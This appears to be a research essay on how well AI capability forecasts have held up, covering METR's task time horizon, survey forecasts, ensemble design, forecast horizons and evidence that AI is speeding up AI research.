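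A few weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR then had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. On 5 March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

So far the January forecast looks better. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to that forecast's median and about a quarter of Cotra's March guess. But it is too early to call the March guess wrong, because it was about the kind of tasks METR used at the time, and METR measured the 27 hours on new tasks. The year is also not quite over.

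If the January forecast followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it implied only about a 1 percent chance of more than 100 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra considered that the likely outcome. Whatever happens, a revision this large means that either the January range was too narrow or Cotra gave too much weight in March to one model and some striking demonstrations.

About a dozen METR employees had answered an informal poll on the same question in late 2025, when the longest time horizon METR had measured for any model was 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, they gave a 68 percent chance that the longest would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29 percent chance that it would exceed 32. These chances were conditional on METR still publishing a comparable measure, which they thought about 60 percent likely.

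Their answers imply a median of about 22 hours. Doubling every seven months from 2 hours 42 minutes would have given only about 10 hours, so the staff expected faster growth than their organisation's headline trend. If 27 hours stands as the year's result, only the first event happened, and the average squared error of their two probabilities is 0.09. Someone who answered 50 percent to both questions would score 0.25. Both questions depend on the same outcome, so this counts as only one successful forecast.

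### Surveys

Surveys cover more questions, usually about a year ahead. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The skill column below compares the median forecast with "no change", using the size of the error:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
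|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |
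| Americans who call technology the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

The forecasts were more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five benchmarks. They were too low on four, but only slightly on two of those. On Cybench, many respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores because they make a model look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected models to approach the maximum score sooner than the models did.

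The forecasts did worse outside benchmarks. Revenue came to nearly twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the starting value, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, while the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But tripling the true total would still have given only $19.2 billion. For public concern, a prediction of no change would have been much closer than the forecasts were.

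Survey respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its risk ratings for its models in each of four categories. OpenAI later dropped one category and raised its ratings in the other three. The median forecasts for those three increases were 60, 30 and 65 percent. Their average squared error is 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent each time.

Half of these respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those with shorter timelines predicted faster progress on benchmarks, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall.

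The 100 percent ceiling on benchmark scores also limits forecast errors. A forecast of 88 percent, for example, can be too low by at most 12 points. The task time horizon has no such ceiling, and errors in forecasting it compound over time. Accurate one-year forecasts of benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that three-year forecasts of the task time horizon will be accurate.

The writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of forecasts over 18 months in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Professional-level forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September.

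### Forecasts that ran too high

Forecasts have also overestimated progress. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a task time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours that month, or 3.6 hours on the revised tasks. Models passed eight hours about half a year later.

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on the quantity measured. It predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that month that the best score was 75 percent, up from about 64 percent when the scenario was published. The best score had risen about half as much as predicted, and it was still below 85 percent at the end of the year.

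By November 2026, several members of the group behind *AI 2027* thought reality was ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI is speeding up AI research about five months earlier than in the scenario. Naam finds that reality is behind the scenario on the length of real tasks AI can complete. At an 80 percent success rate, the scenario's figures are 111 times what OpenAI reports from its internal work and 114 times what Google reports. Whether *AI 2027* was accurate therefore depends on which prediction is checked. The two comparisons do not contradict each other, because research can speed up even if models often fail at long, messy tasks.

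The same group has greatly revised its forecasts. In August 2026 its most bullish author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team without AI. In November, all its authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Nobody can score either forecast yet, but a shift of a year or more within three months suggests that such dates are uncertain by at least that much.

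### How error has grown with lead time

METR's seven-month trend was too low by 1.1 doublings after five months, 1.3 after eight, 2.0 after 11 and 1.9 after 20. The error at 20 months was less than twice the error at five, whereas a constant error in the growth rate alone would have made it four times as large. Growth may have been unusually fast during 2025, or the new tasks may have lowered the last measurement.

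The four errors are not independent, because a forecast that has fallen behind by month five is likely to still be behind at month 11. The record since March 2025 contains only one test at a lead time of 20 months and two non-overlapping tests at ten months. By comparison, Buizza and Leutbecher based their weather horizons on 107 forecasts.

Many of these forecasts are checked against the same or related outcomes, so they provide less evidence about accuracy than the same number of independent tests would. Cotra's forecasts, the staff poll and METR's trend are all checked against the same November measurement. The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey cover the same year and many of the same models, and Epoch AI notes that scores on them tend to rise together.

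The direction of the errors seems to depend on how much of the past a forecaster used. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 stood at 5.3 hours. METR's three doubling times from January 2026 give these forecasts for a year later:

| Data used for the growth rate | Forecast for November 2026 | Compared with 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 19 hours | too low by a factor of 1.4 |
| Since 2023 | 37 hours | too high by a factor of 1.4 |
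| Since 2024 | 93 hours | too high by a factor of 3.4 |

The long-term average rate gave a forecast that was too low, and the rate from the most recent burst gave one that was much too high. Cotra's March guess may also prove much too high. In March 2025, however, the fast recent rate was the better guide, so the record does not yet support a rule about how many years of data to use. The change of tasks could also alter the ranking in this table.

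METR's longest published forecast may soon get its first real test. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80 percent interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for when models would handle month-long tasks, which take a person 167 hours. Reaching 167 hours from 27 takes 2.6 more doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would get there in about September 2027, well before the interval begins. Even at the old rate of seven months per doubling, they would get there around the middle of 2028, a few months before it begins.

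## What would an ensemble of AI capability forecasts contain, and what would its spread miss?

An ensemble of AI capability forecasts would vary the assumptions about how capable models are now, how fast capability has been growing, the shape of the growth curve, and inputs such as computing power, money and regulation. Forecasters already vary most of these assumptions, but usually one at a time. The spread would miss any error that all the forecasts share, such as relying on a benchmark that overstates what models can do in real work.

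### Present capability

METR varies the starting point by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples its task families, allowing repeats, then resamples the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, and refits the model's success curve. It does this many times and publishes the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the resulting task time horizons.

These ranges are wide. Claude Opus 4.5 had a task time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, with a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR writes in its note on the method's limits that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

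For Claude Opus 4.6, the range of 5.3 to 66 hours extends much further above the 12-hour estimate than below it, because the model could do nearly all of the tasks. None of them takes a person more than 30 hours, so the data do little to rule out a very high value. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the range covers 13 months of progress.

Bootstrapping varies only which tasks and attempts count. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling choices, changed other parts of the method and recalculated the figure for Claude Opus 4.6:

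| Change to the method | Task time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human task times | 7.6 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has not published | 7.2 hours |
| Use only unpublished tasks and correct for noise | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, giving the model better results lowers its score, which looks wrong but follows from the shape of the fitted curve. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve fall slowly. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

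The noise correction is large because estimates of how long tasks take humans are imprecise. METR estimates that 80 percent of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80 percent of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest times on the list are therefore likely to be overestimates. METR is very unsure how large the correction should be and can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60 percent reduction.

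All the changes in the table lower the estimate, and the last one takes it to the bottom of the published range. An ensemble built by bootstrapping alone might therefore be centred too high for this model. But ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 found an error in the other direction. METR's task lengths leave out the people who failed at a task, and including them raises the task time horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

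When ErnestScribbler treated the human times as uncertain in the same reanalysis, the ranges for individual models became only 14 percent wider, because separate errors on more than 200 tasks largely cancel out. But an error shared across the tasks, if it were as large as the typical difference between two people, would shift every task time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in the same direction.

Such a shift changes the estimates for old and new models by the same factor, so ErnestScribbler's doubling times stayed within 10 percent of the original. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move a milestone's date by about four months if capability doubles every 3.6 months, or by about eight months if it doubles every seven.

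ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias, whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are compared with the short ones, and the growth rate would be wrong too. METR warns in its note on the method's limits that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempt, so systematic errors in estimating their lengths could distort the speed-up measured in 2025.

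### The growth rate

Small differences in doubling time become large differences in capability:

| Doubling time | Growth after one year | Growth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times |

Starting from 27 hours, the slowest of these members reaches about 290 hours after two years, and the fastest reaches about 2,700. In human working time, those are projects of seven weeks and 16 months.

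A statistical range for the growth rate would be much narrower than the spread of doubling times in this table. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a single constant rate to METR's January 2026 data and got a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 percent range of 3.7 to 5.1. METR's original doubling time of 7 months and its latest of 3.6 both fall outside that range. The range covers the noise in one set of tasks over one period, while the published doubling times differ mainly because METR used different tasks and periods. Moss also warns that the range is too narrow because the calculation treats human task times as exact.

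An ensemble should therefore include members fitted to different periods, though this gives only limited protection against error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of METR's first paper on the subject, reported that the growth rate for 2023 to 2025, without the shortest tasks, was within 11 percent of the rate for 2019 to 2025. Less than a year later, METR's revised figures put growth since 2023 at about 1.5 times the rate since 2019. An ensemble built from the two periods in March 2025 would have had hardly any spread, and all its members would have predicted growth that was too slow.

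The choice of measure also matters. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data but measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual measure over the same period. Over a year, the first rate gives an 80-fold increase and the second a 3.4-fold increase. One reason for the difference is that people also fail more often on long tasks, so a model can overtake them without succeeding half the time. Combining both rates in one ensemble would be a mistake, because they are forecasts of different quantities.

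### The shape of the curve

Epoch AI's test of eight curves could not settle how fast progress is accelerating, and Moss found the same with a different method. Four curves fitted METR's data about equally well. One has a constant doubling time, two accelerate, and one levels off. These are the dates at which the first three reach tasks of one working month and of 125 working years, with 95 percent ranges:

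| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The central dates from three of the curves span ten months for the nearer milestone and 31 months for the further one. The fourth curve almost never reaches either. If all four had equal weight, about a quarter of the ensemble would give no date, and an average date would hide this. Moss also tried a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, but the data did not change the date assumed at the start.

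The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, depends heavily on the same choice. One of its settings controls whether each doubling of the task time horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to METR, changing that setting alone can move the predicted arrival of the first "Automated Coder", roughly an AI that can take over programming from people, between 2028 and 2050. A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the model, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

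A short calculation shows why the setting is so powerful. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

4 × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) months

Thirteen doublings would take the task time horizon from 27 hours to about 110 working years.

| r | Two doublings | Thirteen doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (each doubling is faster) | 7.6 months | 30 months |
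| 1 (constant) | 8 months | 52 months |
| 1.1 (each doubling is slower) | 8.4 months | 98 months |

The three forecasts are less than a month apart after two doublings, which is too little for METR's measurements to detect, but more than five years apart after thirteen. When r is 0.9, the sum stays below 40 months however many doublings it includes, so the task time horizon becomes infinite at 40 months. Palmer's limit for weather forecasts comes from the same kind of sum.

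METR sees a good argument for an eventual acceleration of this kind, because an AI that could do any task a person can would have an infinite task time horizon. The argument does not give a value for r, and METR notes there is little data on r.

### Compute, money and regulation

A trend continues only if whatever drives it continues. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) varies one such driver, computing power, with a simple rule:

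future capability growth = future compute growth × (past capability growth ÷ past compute growth)

Growth here means logarithmic growth, such as doublings per year. Suppose compute has been doubling twice a year and the task time horizon three times a year. If compute then doubles only once a year, the rule gives 1.5 doublings of the time horizon a year, or one every eight months. After two years, the time horizon would be 8 times its starting value instead of 64 times.

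The paper estimates the ratio from OpenAI's models, because OpenAI has the most data on both quantities. It takes future compute growth from the company's spending plans up to 2030. The slowdown delays milestones more for longer tasks than for shorter ones, and more at 80 percent reliability than at 50 percent, because models reach the nearer milestones while growth is still fast.

The weak point is the assumption that the ratio stays fixed. A new training method might raise it, and so might AI that does more of the research. An ensemble could vary the ratio, but past data from one company are little help in deciding how much to vary it.

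Regulation could enter the same calculation as a limit on compute growth, though its probability is much harder to estimate. AI forecasts may also influence regulation, whereas weather forecasts don't change the weather. Fithian reports that METR's chart helped start a campaign for slower AI development, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders joined.

It would be better to run a separate ensemble for each assumed path of compute and regulation, as climate scientists do for emissions. Readers could then see how much of the range comes from decisions that people have not yet made.

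### A small ensemble

An ensemble for one assumed path might have 18 members, one for each combination of three starting points, three growth rates and two shapes. The starting points are 27 hours, 27 hours divided by 2.3, and 27 hours multiplied by 2.3. The growth rates are doubling times of 7, 4 and 3.6 months. In one shape the growth rate stays constant, and in the other it rises each year by one doubling per year.

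With capability measured in doublings, the variance after t years has three parts:

starting point: 0.96

growth rate: 0.49 · t²

shape: 0.06 · t⁴

This is the method that Hawkins and Sutton used for climate projections. It gives these shares of the total:

| | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 64% | 9% | 2% |
| Growth rate | 32% | 42% | 23% |
| Shape | 4% | 49% | 75% |
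| Spread (one standard deviation), as a factor either way | 2.3 | 9.4 | 150 |

If these members are at all realistic, measuring today's models better would considerably improve a one-year forecast but barely improve a five-year one.

The shares depend on which members the forecaster includes. The seven-month rate did badly in every test since March 2025, so a forecaster might reasonably drop it. The growth rate's share at three years then falls from 42 percent to 4 percent, and the spread falls from a factor of 9.4 to 5.7. Dropping that one member would make the forecast look much more certain, even though nothing about AI had changed. Weather services settle such questions by comparing the spread with thousands of past errors. AI forecasters would have to use judgement, so the spread would partly reflect their opinions about which members to include.

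### A scale without equal steps

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. A rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 °C to 30 °C. We can't say whether a ten-point rise on the ECI is always the same increase in capability, because the spacing of its points depends on the S-curve that Epoch AI assumes for every benchmark. Other curves would fit the scores about as well but space the models differently, though Lewis accepts that the broad picture would stay the same.

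The objection to the task time horizon is that it may grow exponentially because a slightly harder task often takes a person several times as long. Steady gains in ability would then appear as exponential gains in hours. Lewis finds that each six-percentage-point rise in score on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. In Lewis's figures, the time horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If each added minute represented the same gain in capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been bigger than all earlier progress combined.

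Forecasters can still predict METR's measure, because "a 20 percent chance of more than 40 hours" is just as easy to score whether or not hours are equal steps of capability. But the choice of scale affects how they should report the spread. Members at 100, 200 and 400 hours are evenly spaced in doublings but not in hours, so their standard deviation depends on the scale, while their order does not. For the same reason, anyone who forecasts "accelerating capability" needs to name the scale.

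Lewis's other argument is a greater threat to an ensemble because it concerns the trend itself. The ECI and the task time horizon both sped up around 2024, when many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and step-by-step reasoning appeared. In the ECI, the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's task suite has a similar transition, where models finish the very short tasks and move on to longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like a speed-up at that transition. Forecasters often treat the agreement between the two measures as confirmation, but an ensemble split evenly between them would then contain the same false acceleration in every member.

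Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. WeirdML was the only measure in Epoch AI's test that did not show an acceleration. That fits Lewis's explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark rather than several joined together, but it also fits Epoch AI's explanation that companies did not train for tasks of that kind. Epoch AI accepts that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is hard to check as it did on its measures. The false acceleration Lewis describes should happen only once, so a further acceleration on a fixed set of tasks would suggest that it is not the full explanation.

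### Benchmark tasks and real work

To support the claim that benchmark trends overstate what AI does in companies, Naam converts ECI scores into METR's measure and gets 26.7 hours at an 80 percent success rate for the best models of 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies company estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes.

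Part of the gap may come from Naam's conversion, since the 26.7 hours is a reconstruction and not a METR measurement. Figures for 80 percent success also depend on the method. For one of the best models of late 2025, METR's method gave 42 minutes and Moss's gave about 5. A statistician who works with METR replied to Moss with a third method that gave roughly twice METR's figure for recent models. The figures also depend on which people are timed. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers completed maintenance tasks on METR's code about ten times as fast as the people METR hired to be timed. If a company measures tasks by how long its own experienced staff would take, its figures will be lower for that reason alone. Even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of 13 to 18 times.

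METR agrees with much of this. In its note on limits, it says a time horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can hand over tasks of that length, and that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and companies can train models on anything a computer can mark automatically. METR still stands by the growth rate, which it considers more important than any one model's exact horizon.

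The benchmark growth rate holds for real work only if the gap between the two is constant. A constant gap of 133 times is about seven doublings, which would delay every milestone in real work by about two years at 3.6 months per doubling, or four years at seven months. A forecaster could correct for that. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months of data from one company are weak evidence of a trend. But if Naam is right, real work has a slower growth rate, which an ensemble of benchmark trends would not include however many members it had.

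Evidence from inside Anthropic points towards faster progress, but METR says much of what it saw there, and could not publish, had several plausible interpretations. Kinniment and colleagues find that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

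### Members that share their errors

All the members described so far are based on the same few dozen AI models and few hundred tasks. METR points out in its note on limits that models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks, which makes comparisons between two models more accurate than either model's own figure. This is a drawback for an ensemble, because if the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every starting point is too high. The bootstrapped ranges cannot show this shared error because METR calculates them separately for each model.

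Adding more benchmarks helps less than it seems to. In a comment on *Against the METR graph*, Transformer's writer argues that similar trends on other benchmarks do not confirm METR's trend, because many of these benchmarks rely on guesses of how long tasks take people, their tasks are also unrealistic, and companies train their models hard for all of them.

Asking experts instead of fitting curves would not remove the problem, because many experts start from METR's chart, as Cotra did. Transformer quotes a Google DeepMind engineer calling the benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI matters. The formula for shared errors among climate models applies here. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average is only as accurate as that of 1.2 independent forecasters. Even if their forecasts differed widely, all of them could be too low.

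### How many forecasts a test would need

A hindcast gives a first idea of how an ensemble might have done. Four members that start from one hour in March 2025, with doubling times of 3, 4, 5 and 7 months to span the rates that Kwa and colleagues gave then, would have produced these forecasts:

| Lead time | Range of the four members | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.6 to 3.2 hours | 3.6 hours |
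| 8 months | 2.2 to 6.3 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 11 months | 3 to 13 hours | about 12 hours |
| 20 months | 7 to 102 hours | up to 27 hours |

The outcome fell inside the range in three of the four rows, but all four share one starting date, so they are closer to one test than to four. The 20-month range is also so wide that the outcome was unlikely to fall outside it.

A proper test of the spread needs many forecasts with independent errors. Suppose forecasters publish ranges that they expect to contain the outcome 80 percent of the time. If errors follow a bell curve and the ranges are half as wide as they should be, they will contain the outcome 48 percent of the time. With 14 independent forecasts, one could call the spread too narrow if six or more outcomes fell outside their ranges. This rule would wrongly reject a correct spread 4 percent of the time and detect the half-width one 83 percent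 of the time.

The number depends on how large a fault the test should find, and on whether it uses the size of each error or only counts misses. With at most a 5 percent chance of condemning a correct spread and at least about an 80 percent chance of catching a narrow one, the test needs:

| Stated spread | Counting misses | Using the size of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Half as wide as it should be | 14 forecasts | 7 forecasts |
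| Three-quarters as wide | about 70 forecasts | about 35 forecasts |

The second column needs fewer forecasts because large misses count for more than small ones, but it depends more on the assumption of a bell curve.

Forecasts of one measure with a lead time of one year provide only one non-overlapping test a year. Detecting even that the spread is half as wide as it should be would take 7 to 14 years, and twice as long for a lead time of two years. Forecasting five benchmarks at once would shorten this, but not fivefold. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the five would count as fewer than two independent tests a year.

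The measure would also have to last that long. METR introduced its revised tasks in January 2026, and its progress report for that winter described them as nearly exhausted. By November, METR had moved to new ones. A one-year forecast issued now is likely to be scored on tasks that do not exist yet. Forecasters could convert between the two scales if METR also tested older models on the new tasks.

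Forecasts three months ahead would give 14 results in three and a half years. They would mostly test the starting point, which causes most of the spread at short lead times, rather than the shape of the curve, which causes most of it after three years. Forecasts that were accurate during steady growth could also fail at the next trend break. Hindcasts from before 2025 could add cases, but whoever builds them already knows that reasoning models arrived in 2024 and would have to choose ensemble members as if they didn't know.

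## Should AI capability forecasts state a horizon, and what would the statement say?

AI forecasters should state a horizon when they predict a single measure a few months or a year ahead, as long as they also say how few tests the horizon is based on. For later dates, they have almost no past errors to calculate a horizon from. The best-known publishers currently give other kinds of warning.

### What publishers say now

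METR's results page gives no lead time up to which its exponential curve has predicted well. Its warning about measurements above 16 hours concerns how capable a model METR can measure, not how far ahead the curve can be extended. METR says it fits an exponential because straight lines and hyperbolas fitted the data up to March 2025 less well, and because small differences in early data can greatly change where an S-curve levels off.

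Other writers extend the line themselves. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, extends the trend to tasks that take a person a week (in 2028), a month (2029) and a year (2031). It warns that single measurements are noisy and advises policymakers to watch the slope. But it presents all three dates the same way, although they are about two, three and five years ahead. The nearest date, 2028, already looks too late. Going from 27 hours in November 2026 to a 40-hour week takes only 0.6 of a doubling, or about four months even at the old seven-month rate.

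Epoch AI comes closest to stating a tested range. Its April 2026 study tested nothing beyond a year, but readers have to infer that limit from the methods section.

The AI Futures Project publishes probability distributions for the dates of AI milestones and tries to revise them every quarter. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after three months of new evidence. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that the project's method of forecasting from METR's task time horizon had "huge weaknesses". The forecasters added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and felt "somewhat more confident". Three months later they revised their dates sharply again.

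In the group's November post, Lifland and colleagues used something like an ensemble of methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. The central estimates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on the same recent evidence of faster progress at Anthropic, so they would share an error if that evidence is misleading.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the evidence for governments, describes scenarios for AI progress. According to a summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, progress up to 2030 could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. Almost any outcome would fit one of these scenarios, so nobody can use them to measure forecast error.

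### Proposals to correct the ranges

*The Validation Crisis*, a book by Saks (2026), applies a correction from finance to AI forecasts. A trader who tries 200 strategies and reports only the best one will overstate how well it is likely to do, so financial analysts reduce the reported result according to the number of attempts. Saks argues that AI forecasters also try many curves, periods and assumptions, and should widen their ranges according to how many they tried. Saks calls the result a "Deflated Capability Forecast". Saks also asks forecasters to reconstruct old forecasts using only the information available at the time and score them, as weather services do with hindcasts.

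Before doing the calculation, Saks predicted that the correction would widen the range of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast by a factor of at least 2.3. The actual factor was 1.285, and Saks reports that the prediction failed.

The smaller factor would not have helped METR's forecast of month-long tasks much. The forecast's 80 percent interval starts in late 2028, but the current pace points to about September 2027. Widening the interval by a factor of 1.285 moves its start to about the middle of 2028, which is still too late, while a factor of 2.3 moves it to about the middle of 2027. The correction depends on how many alternatives a forecaster tried, which is little evidence of whether AI progress will change speed. Saks also concedes that forecasters rarely disclose this number and that the original method assumes stationary, independent data.

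Past errors give a rougher correction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that when AI company leaders predicted something for six months ahead, someone who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. This error range is usable, but it comes from a single 18-month period.

### What a stated horizon would add

Stating a horizon would separate the part of a forecast supported by a track record from the part that only extrapolates a trend. The policymakers' explainer could have kept its three dates and added that no one had yet tested METR's trend more than about a year ahead.

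Stating a horizon would also make forecasters easier to compare, because those who used the same measure, reference forecast and tolerance could compare their errors directly. At present they often predict different things. An Automated Coder replaces a company's programmers, while a superhuman AI researcher replaces its whole research staff, so switching between these milestones hides how far a forecast has moved. Even within one survey, Saks notes, AI researchers' median dates differed by 60 to 105 years depending on whether the question was about machines that outperform people or about the full automation of jobs.

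A shrinking horizon can also be a warning. Suppose a forecaster assumes that capability doubles every D months, but it really doubles every d months, where d is shorter. Ignoring all other errors, the forecast is too low by a factor of two after

1 ÷ (1/d − 1/D) months

METR's original tasks give these results for a forecast that assumes seven months:

| Models used to measure the real pace | Doubling time | Months until the forecast is too low by a factor of two |
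|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 80 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 24 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 7 |

All three rows use the same set of tasks, so METR's later revision did not cause the change. When the horizon falls from 80 months to seven, the forecaster should replace the growth rate, even if nobody yet knows which curve fits best.

### Too few tests

The record is very short. Epoch AI's hindcasts could begin only once each curve had enough early data, which leaves room for few forecasts that do not overlap:

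| Measure | Start of the test period | One-year tests by April 2026 | Six-month tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task time horizon | January 2024 | 2 | 4 |
| ECI | June 2024 | 1 | 3 |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 1 | 3 |
| WeirdML index | January 2025 | 1 | 2 |

The four measures also cover many of the same models, so the five one-year tests are not five independent ones.

So few tests say little about the typical error. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the 80 percent range for the true typical error is:

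| Independent past forecasts | True typical error, as a multiple of the measured one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 to 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.72 to 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.84 to 1.3 |

After two forecasts, the true error could easily be three times as large as the measured one, so stating a horizon to the nearest month would be wrong. A skill horizon based on statistical significance, like Buizza and Leutbecher's, would hardly be possible either, because almost no difference would be significant.

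But forecasters who publish no horizon are extrapolating from the same short record. Leaving the errors out doesn't make their forecasts more reliable, and it keeps readers from seeing that there were only two tests. Forecasters should report a tolerance horizon, the number of tests behind it, and how much shorter it could be. They can also publish many forecasts for three and six months ahead, which can be checked sooner.

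### AI that speeds up AI research

Past forecast errors are a poor guide to future ones if the process that produced them changes. AI may now be causing such a change by doing more of the research.

The main evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

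Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz reports that adding unreleased models raised an estimate of about 1.7, from an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. A forecast horizon for public models may therefore not reflect a change that has already happened inside a company.

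The result surprised forecasters. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 percent in even their most aggressive model. Events given a 4 percent chance should occasionally happen even if the forecaster is reliable, so one surprise proves little. But Mowshowitz says that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either.

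If better AI makes research faster, and faster research makes better AI, growth could keep speeding up and extrapolations would soon be too low. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) breaks this loop into three steps: more capable AI does more research work, the extra work raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first step is now much stronger. The second step is less certain, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. A doubling of speed without a shortage of compute shows that compute does not already block progress, but a shortage could still appear later.

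The recent acceleration may have a more ordinary explanation, which is that Anthropic scaled up the training used for reasoning models later than OpenAI did. If so, the acceleration would be a single step and not the start of a feedback loop. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that continues into late 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that each company shows only one doubling of speed on the ECI, OpenAI's in 2024 with reasoning models and Anthropic's in late 2025. Outsiders cannot easily decide between the two explanations, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. METR reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

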